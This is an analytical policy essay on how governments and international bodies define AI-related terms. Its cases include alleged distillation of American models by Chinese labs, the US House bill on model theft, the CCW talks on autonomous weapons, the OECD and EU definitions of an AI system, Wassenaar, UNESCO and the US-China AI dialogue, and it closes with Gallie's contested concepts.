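The definitions are also hard to apply to purchased conversations. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic alleges SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Anthropic also says that resellers often save customers' exchanges without the customers' knowledge. A buyer may never have sent a request, opened an account or agreed to any terms. The House bill's conditions all concern "such querying", so they fit the reseller much better than the buyer. Yet the student model learns the same things it would have learned if the buyer had asked the questions. A government worried about capability would want to cover this purchase, while one concerned with contracts would have to look further up the supply chain. The people whose conversations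 the reseller sold also have a privacy complaint, which none of the definitions mentions.

The agencies' list of models they say Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, including commercially, and doesn't forbid training another model on its answers. If Moonshot downloaded gpt-oss-20b and ran it on its own machines, it is hard to see what was unauthorized. Moonshot might have broken a cloud company's terms by using the model there through a false account, but then the wrong would be against the cloud company. The House bill wouldn't apply to this case because it covers only closed models. The inclusion of gpt-oss-20b suggests that the agencies were recording every American model Moonshot had learned from, whether or not it needed permission.

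### The advisory as evidence

The three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They allege that the government probably knew about the extraction, not that it directed it. They also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development.

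The amount of data is poor evidence for that inference. DeepSeek's V3 technical report gives 14.8 trillion tokens for initial training. Ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. But the later stages of training use far less text and have a large effect on skills such as coding, so a small amount of good data can matter a lot. A better test would compare two versions of a student model, one trained with the distilled data and one without it.

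For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models involved and the skills taken, but don't explain how they know. Intelligence agencies often have reasons to protect their sources, but without an explanation, outsiders can check only whether the lists make sense, and part of the DeepSeek list appears not to make sense.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. They date R1 to early 2025. At least eight of the 12 models came out after the original R1, but DeepSeek kept releasing new versions, several of them under the old names.

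| American models on the list | Released | First DeepSeek version they could plausibly have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | The original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
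| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | Updates from September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

If "R1 and V3" means the whole families, later versions therefore remove the apparent impossibility, but the agencies' own dates still conflict. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all appeared after the middle of 2025, so DeepSeek couldn't have distilled them in the stated period. The most likely explanation is a drafting error, such as placing a list from a longer investigation under a heading with an earlier end date. This doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent, but the list isn't proof that the original R1, which surprised investors in January 2025, depended on Claude.

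The agencies' claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 narrowly passes a similar check. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 was available only from 9 to 12 June 2026 and then from 1 July. Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That leaves about 18 days, or 29 if Moonshot kept training until 27 July, when it planned to publish the weights. This is enough time to collect answers for a final stage of training, but too little for Fable 5 to have shaped the whole model.

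The Insider also reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This is good evidence that K3's training data contained text from Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there. Moonshot could have requested it, bought it or copied it from public web pages. Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială* reports that Moonshot denied the accusation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and others credited K3's technical innovations. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who made the accusation, also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. If it did, both the chips and distillation may account for K3's strength.

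Anthropic gives more detail than the agencies. In February it reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across three companies, and said it had matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders can't inspect the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. Anthropic later attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, which it alleges was secretly passing its own customers' questions to Claude and saving "at least a portion" of the results. That count may therefore include exchanges that served only to answer customers, which would be deception but not distillation.

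### China's denial and counter-accusation

The Commerce Ministry had already responded to American threats of sanctions on 27 July, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It called the accusation unjustified and said that Chinese companies had long worked on basic research and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA* reports that the ministry also cited an appeal by nearly 200 American start-ups against a ban on Chinese open models.

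The reply of 9 September went further. A spokesperson said that the accusation had no basis in fact or law, and that the United States was using its security agencies to serve private companies' interests. The ministry also accused some American companies of abusing their dominant positions through "overly broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms". It said the United States wants to preserve a monopoly over computing power and data. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports a promise of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies on this pretext, and an offer of talks.

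This reply combines a denial that the companies did what the agencies describe with a justification that distillation is normal. The published evidence isn't strong enough to make the denial unreasonable in every case. The justification only answers objections to the technique itself, which Anthropic and the agencies also call legitimate. If a company used stolen cards to open thousands of accounts, other companies' honest use of distillation is no defence.

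The complaint about unfair terms is more substantial, because it disputes the terms that make the use "unauthorized" in the first place. Anthropic, citing national security, doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory can't become an authorized customer even if it would follow the rules. If the terms are an abuse of market power, breaking them is less serious. But the ministry would need to show that American companies have such power, which is difficult when Chinese open models compete with theirs. A seller's refusal to serve a market also doesn't give buyers there a right to defraud the seller.

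American companies have faced a version of this argument at home. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's February accusation in a long debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". In 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse keeping pirated copies. Someone who accepts that ruling could judge distillation by how a developer acquired the answers instead of whether its model learned from them. Under that test, using stolen keys would be wrong, but training Alpaca would not. American companies would also have little basis, apart from contracts, for claiming a right to stop other developers from training on their models' outputs.

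### Bills and sanctions

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of bill 8283 by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* dates the vote to 22 April and describes a White House memorandum on foreign distillation issued the next day. As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify attackers and the sellers of fraudulent accounts, and require it to publish a list of the attackers. The president could block the identified companies' property. Officials would also have to vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, but only for attacks they identified after the department's first assessment.

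Officials could infer a company's purpose from the volume, timing and focus of its requests. The State Department couldn't publish an American developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, so a company might appear on the list without the public seeing why. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that critics propose requiring a public summary of the evidence for each accusation and protecting open-source development and safety research. They would also define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This definition would exclude Alpaca and Orca if their makers used honest accounts, but it would probably also exclude SenseTime's alleged purchases.

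The bill hadn't become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a separate bipartisan bill that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on distillation attacks. The administration can already add companies to the Entity List, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that it had not done so over distillation as of mid-October.

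Congress has made more progress on hardware. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that leaders of both chambers agreed in early December to attach three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the new Congress sits from January. If the current Congress doesn't pass bill 8283 before then, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and can then reconsider its definition of an attack.

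## How international bodies agree on a definition

A majority vote can change the definition of an attack in the House bill on model extraction. Most international bodies work by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no member objects, so a single government can block a definition it dislikes. To get around this, diplomats can negotiate a provisional text, borrow an existing definition, list particular items instead of defining a class, leave the term undefined, or let each party use its own word.

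### A provisional text: autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is roughly one that selects and attacks targets by itself after a person activates it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the term depends on what a weapon does. A person may make every targeting decision for a remotely operated drone, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

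Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. After about a decade of talks, the parties gave a group of governmental experts until the end of 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the mandate as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or something weaker.

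The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists five versions of the part on what an autonomous weapon is, all from the ten months to September 2025. In den Bosch called this part a working characterization, which delegates could use to discuss the weapons without accepting it as a legal definition.

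The whole draft was also subject to the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This lets a government accept a broad description of the weapons because the draft prohibits very few of them, then withdraw its acceptance if other delegates add prohibitions. Without the rule, it would have to fight over each phrase in case the phrase later worked against it. But the rule also lets delegates reopen a phrase they all accepted a year earlier, and a government that wants no agreement can hold up the entire text by objecting to one part.

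#### The drafts of 2024 and 2025

The British disarmament group Article 36 reproduced the July 2024 draft in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*. The later wording is from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025. LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.

| July 2024 | December 2025 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "a weapon system" | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | Treats linked sensors, software and launchers as one system |
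| "after activation" | No equivalent | Removes the point from which to start looking for human involvement |
| "can select and engage a target" | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | Adds a task the system must be able to perform |
| "without further intervention by a human operator" | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | Disregards what people do outside these tasks |
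| Also covers weapons that need "only nominal human input" | No equivalent | May leave out systems in which a person has a token role |
| No equivalent | Still covers a system if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)" | Keeps systems that people have told what to look for |
| "Lethal" unexplained | Still covers a system if it can be used without killing anyone | Weakens the word "lethal" |
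| Excludes remote-controlled munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance | Mentions "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" | Postpones the exclusions |

The new description of the system closes a loophole. Suppose a drone's camera finds vehicles, a computer in a truck chooses one, and a separate launcher fires at it. Under the 2024 draft, a government could have claimed that the launcher alone was the weapon system and that it only fired on command. The 2025 draft treats all three as one system if they are functionally integrated.

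Dropping the sentence on nominal input may open another loophole. Suppose a computer proposes a target every two seconds and a tired soldier presses a button to approve each one without looking. The 2024 draft clearly covered this arrangement, and Article 36 welcomed the sentence as protection against bad-faith readings. Under the 2025 draft, a government could argue that pressing the button is an intervention. The draft later calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but only over systems that meet the characterization, so this requirement wouldn't apply if the soldier's intervention took the system outside it.

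Mines are another hard case. Article 36 accepted that mines met the 2024 description, which is why the draft needed to exclude them by name. The 2025 draft does not, and whether a mine that explodes under pressure can "identify" a target depends on what that word means.

The 2025 draft also began with words in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute in diplomatic drafts. The bracketed words would have limited the characterization to the scope of the CCW, which covers armed conflict. An autonomous weapon used by police could then fall outside the characterization, even if an identical weapon used by an army was covered.

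#### The disputes over "identify" and "lethal"

*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes the September 2025 session where delegates argued about both words. Varella works for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that wants autonomous weapons banned.

The chair's draft for that session said only "select and engage", and a few delegations wanted to restore "identify" from an earlier version. They meant different things by it. Some meant recognising an object that matches a target profile, which is a description such as the shape and heat of a tank. Others seemed to mean developing the profile itself. The second meaning would exclude many existing weapons, because engineers write their profiles in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed including the word and explaining it. The December draft included the word without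 directly explaining it, but the clause on parameters partly clarifies its meaning. If a system still counts when an operator has specified what it should look for, then "identify" can't require the system to develop the profile itself.

The dispute over "lethal" had gone on for a decade. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep the word because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and others considered it unnecessary. They argued that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill. Lethality is also an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of the weapon, and an autonomous weapon can injure people or destroy buildings without killing anyone.

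The chair kept the word "lethal" but tried to remove most of its effect. An early version in September 2025 defined it as having the capacity to cause death, but added that a system still counted if it could be used without killing anyone. The December draft kept only the addition. An autonomous torpedo that sinks an empty ship is covered, since the same torpedo could sink a crewed one. A drone that can only fire nets at other drones would have failed the September definition, but the December draft doesn't make clear whether it is covered.

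Varella suspects that some governments raised these points to delay negotiations or to limit a future treaty to a few weapons. She observes that supporters of the word "lethal" are mostly heavily armed countries and their allies. That gives them a motive, but the word was in the mandate, so their argument had a basis. A better test of their intentions would be to ask them to name the weapons they want to exclude, without using the word "lethal". Delegates could then debate those weapons directly when they drafted the exclusions.

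#### Inclusion and prohibition

France wanted a wide characterization, and several delegations tried to reassure the others that including a weapon in the characterization doesn't prohibit it. The drafts support them, since the prohibitions in the December text are in a separate section. That section bans the use of systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise can't comply with humanitarian law. It also bans use where people can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. A warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could meet the characterization without breaking any of these rules.

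But inclusion has other consequences. Under the draft, states should limit a system's types of target, area of operation, duration of use and number of attacks, and make sure that people can deactivate it in time. A navy might not want some of these limits on its gun. The current draft doesn't prohibit every weapon it characterizes as autonomous, but a later draft could prohibit more of them. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and a government that owns such weapons knows that a broad characterization would make that ban easier to write.

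#### The consensus of September 2026

At the end of the September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026 there were more than 70, including 66 parties to the convention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus. The convention has 128 parties, so the minister was probably counting every government with the right to object, whether or not it took part.

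Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25, which contains the characterization. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so a system's intended purpose and main function don't matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but hadn't adopted them. Under this reading, a drone sold for remote control is covered if it has a mode in which it hunts for targets by itself, even if the sales brochure never mentions that mode.

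He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class and the system decides which members to attack, the system is still covered. A commander who sends missiles at a column of tanks that her scouts have found has chosen a specific group. If she sends the same missiles to look for any tanks in a valley, she has chosen only a class. The wording alone might not have settled this difference, since both orders name a group in some sense.

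Turkey put its own interpretation of the text on record at the same meeting. It was ready to join the consensus if the characterization was descriptive and the word "must" only restated duties that each country already had. It didn't accept that references to human control required someone to control a weapon directly at every phase of its use. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey's statement is compatible with the chair's explanation, which settled what the paragraph covers, because Turkey was addressing the consequences of being covered.

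#### The conference of November 2026

The parties met again in Geneva in November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

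The disputed word was now "negotiate". Some delegations refused to have it in the new mandate, according to the conference's Swiss president, whom Yeni Şafak quotes from the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The delegations agreed on "develop" instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said "elaborate", according to Anews, but "develop" and "elaborate" may be translations of the same French verb. "Negotiate" suggests that governments are already bargaining over obligations, whereas experts can "develop" an instrument without their governments agreeing to be bound by it.

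The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate, extending the work to 2028. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution from a month earlier in which 163 states had called for negotiations. That resolution came from a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a text over objections. Under the CCW, a few governments could block the same demand, even though they had accepted a description of the weapons in September.

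### Borrowing: the OECD's definition of an AI system

An international body can avoid most of the work of agreeing on a definition by borrowing an existing one. In 2019 the members of the OECD adopted a recommendation on AI that included a definition of an AI system, and they revised the definition in November 2023. The EU and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, both copied most of the revised version in 2024.

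| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Systems operate with varying levels of it |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Also content | Systems vary in it, and in how much they adapt after deployment |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | As in 2023 | As in 2023 | Part of the definition itself |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | As in 2023 | As in 2023 | As in 2023 |

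The revision followed the arrival of chatbots and image generators. A system that writes a poem produces content, which fits awkwardly under predictions, recommendations or decisions. The wording on objectives changed because developers don't always state what a system should aim for, and it may pick up an objective from its training data. The 2023 version also requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs, which helps separate AI from software that only follows rules its programmers wrote.

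The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had instead covered software developed with techniques on an attached list, which included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. The Commission would have been able to update the list. Critics objected that including statistical approaches would bring in much ordinary software. The OECD definition gave EU negotiators an alternative that many other governments had already accepted, and the preamble to the final Act gives alignment with international organisations as an aim. Companies that sell software in several places also benefit if they can apply the same test in each.

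The Council of Europe had another reason to use the OECD's definition of an AI system in its convention on AI and human rights. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations and had already accepted the definition as OECD members. The negotiators could therefore concentrate on what governments had to do, including how far those duties would extend to private companies. The convention says that a system's outputs "may" influence their surroundings where the OECD says "can", which probably makes no practical difference.

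The same words can still acquire different meanings. The OECD recommendation isn't binding, but the EU AI Act carries fines, so companies want to know exactly which systems its definition covers. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that exclude some simple software, such as a program that predicts future values by averaging past ones. A court in a country that has joined the Council of Europe's convention needn't follow these guidelines. The EU also moved autonomy into the main sentence of its definition, so a company can argue that a program with no autonomy isn't an AI system. That would be harder to argue from the OECD's looser remark that systems vary in autonomy.

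A copied definition also doesn't update when the original does. If the OECD revises its definition again, the one in the EU AI Act won't change unless legislators amend it.

### Listing: the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 countries that coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on a list of items, so they don't need to agree on what makes an export dangerous in general.

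One or more members first propose a new entry. Technical experts from the member governments then examine it at meetings during the year. They ask whether the item is important for military capabilities, whether buyers could get it from countries outside the group, whether governments could control its export effectively, and whether the entry can specify the item clearly and objectively. If no member objects, the experts send the entry to the annual plenary meeting, normally in December, which also decides by consensus. Each government then writes the entry into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and one member can approve a sale that another would refuse.

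The entries are much more precise than the texts from Geneva. They contain technical thresholds, notes on exceptions and quotation marks around words that have a special definition elsewhere in the list. The entry for digital computers, for example, uses a measure called adjusted peak performance:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W_nR_n.

Here R is how many trillion 64-bit operations a processor can perform each second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which can apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. A machine with 100 vector processors, each performing a trillion operations a second, scores 90. An exporter can compare this score with the threshold without assessing military risk.

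Precise definitions also cause problems. The formula counts 64-bit operations, as the Top500 test does, so a chip could be excellent for training AI and still add little to the score. When the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, it acted alone and used measures that reflect faster, lower-precision arithmetic. Its later control on model weights had no counterpart on the Wassenaar list either. Wassenaar members had already found with their 2013 entry on "intrusion software" that a carefully specified item can still be hard to separate from legitimate tools.

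The need for consensus also limits the list. Russia is a member and can block additions, which became a much larger obstacle after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China isn't a member, so it doesn't help write the list or commit to following it. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement, with easier terms for countries that adopted equivalent controls. Lists therefore suit governments that already want to restrict much the same things, but they don't give other governments a reason to join.

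### Leaving the term undefined: UNESCO

The 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation "does not have the ambition to provide one single definition of AI", on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, it loosely describes AI as systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour" and typically involve abilities such as reasoning, learning or planning.

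This made it easier for countries with very different laws and industries to agree on principles, but it left important cases open. The recommendation says that governments shouldn't use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. If a welfare ministry ranked citizens with a spreadsheet that adds up points for late payments, its officials could say that a spreadsheet doesn't resemble intelligent behaviour, and its critics could reply that the effect on citizens is the same. Nobody has the authority to settle the dispute, because the recommendation isn't binding and has no court.

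The lack of a definition matters less when a principle would apply without the word "AI". For example, if ranking citizens by their behaviour is wrong, it is wrong whether it is done with AI or a spreadsheet. A definition matters more when governments report how many AI systems they have assessed, because two countries could give very different totals for the same software.

### Separate words: the US-China dialogue

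Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI. The two governments published separate accounts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
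| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for emergencies | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House claimed both sides had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and the Chinese account kept "AI" throughout.

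The two governments probably mean the same technology, since their texts are nearly identical and the Trump administration uses "SI" as a name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people in almost every field. The White House is very unlikely to mean that, because its channel would then have nothing to report on yet, while China's would cover existing systems. Each government can therefore use its own name without changing the agreement. This method is easy to use because each government can publish its own account at home without giving up its preferred term.

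Governments can leave a term unsettled only if the rest of their agreement is clear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel between the two countries or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company's AI agents accidentally broke into an American hospital's computers, an official in Beijing couldn't tell from either "SI incident" or "AI incident" whether to call Washington, so choosing one name would not have helped. Governments can also interpret the same wording differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes a phrase that both governments accepted in May but define differently.

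#### What happened in Shenzhen

The presidents next met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

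The public results were less specific. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

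Bessent made a stronger claim the same day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's claim but much vaguer.

Bessent's own descriptions of the agreement also differ in scope. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which he first referred to "any military decisions that SI makes", then to "major military actions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The first version would seem to require a human decision each time the warship's automatic gun fires at a missile, which may be too slow to save the ship. The other two would probably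 not apply to the gun, since shooting down a missile isn't a major operation. Without a written text, it isn't possible to say which version Xi accepted, if any.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place. The reports describe a conversation between the presidents and don't mention a separate session for officials. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the presidents' meeting. If so, it took place on time under both governments' wording. If the exchange was supposed to be the technical discussion of testing that Bessent had described, there is no public evidence that it happened.

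### Compute concentration and dangerous transfer

No international body appears to have an agreed definition of compute concentration or of a dangerous transfer of AI capability. The OECD has come closest on compute. It has described what AI compute consists of and counts the places where cloud customers can rent AI chips, but it hasn't set a level at which compute becomes too concentrated or decided whose share to measure. UN texts, including the resolutions on capacity-building, mostly discuss unequal access. The *International AI Safety Report* treats market concentration and the release of model weights as possible sources of risk, but it is an expert review of evidence, and governments didn't adopt its terms by supporting the work.

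Governments have gone somewhat further on dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that an AI model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. They described a dangerous capability but didn't specify whether selling access to a model with that capability, publishing its weights or training another model on its answers would be a dangerous transfer.

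The Wassenaar list covers particular transfers, because exporters of listed computers may need a licence. Its members have never had to agree that all the transfers they license are dangerous, or that unlisted ones are safe. Distillation would be harder to add, because the list specifies items and a model's answers are mostly ordinary text and code. Members would have to define which answers an entry covered, or how many a customer could collect before needing permission.

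## Whether a shared definition settles a dispute or postpones it

People who want governments to agree on a definition of compute concentration or dangerous transfer usually hope that it would end an argument. Their reasoning needs three premises:

1. The parties disagree because they mean different things by the same term.
2. Once they share a meaning, they can test their claims.
3. They accept the result of the test.

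A shared definition can settle a dispute when the two sides are counting different things. That may be why one official puts the American share of the world's compute at a fifth and another at three-quarters. If so, they can agree to count H100-equivalents by territory and find the best estimate. People in AI policy often start from different meanings. The Institute for Law & AI cites research by Krafft and colleagues in which AI researchers tended to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers tended to compare it with human performance.

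### Disputes that survive clarification

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that people sometimes keep arguing even after they see that they have been using a word differently. His main examples in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) are art, democracy, social justice and religious traditions. One party thinks democracy is mainly the power of a majority to remove its government, another thinks it is equal access to office, and another thinks it is active participation by citizens. Each can understand the others and still insist that its own use is the proper one. Gallie thought that no argument could resolve such disputes, but that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustained them.

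He explained this with an invented sport. Teams bowl at targets without scores or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. All the teams learned the game by imitating the same original team, but one relies on speed, another on direction and another on swerve. Their supporters disagree about who the champions are because they give different weight to qualities they all saw in the original team.

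Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind. It must credit someone with a valued achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and the achievement's form must change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the concept and have some grasp of their reasons. Finally, all the parties must accept the authority of the same original example, and their competition must plausibly help to develop what was good in it. These last two conditions separate a contested concept from a merely confused one.

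"Compute concentration" doesn't meet Gallie's first condition, because a share of the world's chips isn't a valued achievement. "Sovereign AI" does better, since ministers use it as praise, but a minister who wants domestic chips and an American official who sells cloud services may not have the same original example in mind. They may be using one term for two things, in which case banning the term will help. "Fair access to compute" is closer to what Gallie had in mind. He thought social justice had only two main descriptions, one based on giving people what they have earned and the other on cooperating to provide everyone with a decent life. Similarly, an exporter might say that chips should go to those who developed and paid for them, while a poorer country might say that everyone should have enough to take part. A treaty that defined fair access as a number of chips per million people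 would adopt the second view, so the exporter would have no reason to regard the definition as a clarification.

Even if Gallie is right, a parliament could still define "fair access" for one subsidy scheme. Officials could then check who qualifies while everyone went on arguing about fairness. Gallie also thought this continuing argument could be rational. A wavering supporter may see something in another team's play that gives her a good reason to switch, even if it persuades no one else. A government undecided about chip controls could change its mind in the same way.

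He was less sure that people would behave better if they knew a concept was contested. They might take their opponents' arguments more seriously, or they might give up on persuasion and decide to "cut the cackle". He answered this worry mainly by saying that people who want quick victories never cared much for persuasion.

### Tests that go out of date

Even when two governments agree on a definition, technical change can make its test unreliable. The Institute for Law & AI connects this with the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, legislators can choose their terms freely but don't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time they do know, the terms may be in statutes, contracts and company procedures that are hard to change.

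Two governments that agreed on a training-compute threshold in 2022 could still apply it today and agree on the result, even if it no longer measured what they cared about. To replace it, they would have to discuss what the definition is for, which they had been able to avoid by agreeing on a number.

Governments also need data to apply the test. If cloud providers won't reveal how many chips they own, governments that agree on how to measure each company's share will understand each other's claims but won't be able to check them.

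### Results that the loser rejects

Negotiators who can predict which countries a definition will restrict will argue about the definition. If a proposed rule restricted any country with more than half the world's compute, the United States would escape the restriction if the rule counted cloud regions, but not if it counted the power of AI supercomputers. All the negotiators would know this before the first meeting, so their debate over what to count would be about whether to restrict the United States.

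Such arguments aren't always dishonest. There are real reasons to prefer one unit to the other, and a government's argument can be good even if it also suits its interests. But the third premise holds only if the parties accept a result that hurts them, and they're more likely to do so if they chose the test before they knew whom it would hurt. Two countries with young chip industries might agree on a rule for subsidies because either could become the larger exporter. In a market where everyone already knows who owns the chips, it is mostly too late to choose a test that way.

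### Does agreement only postpone the dispute?

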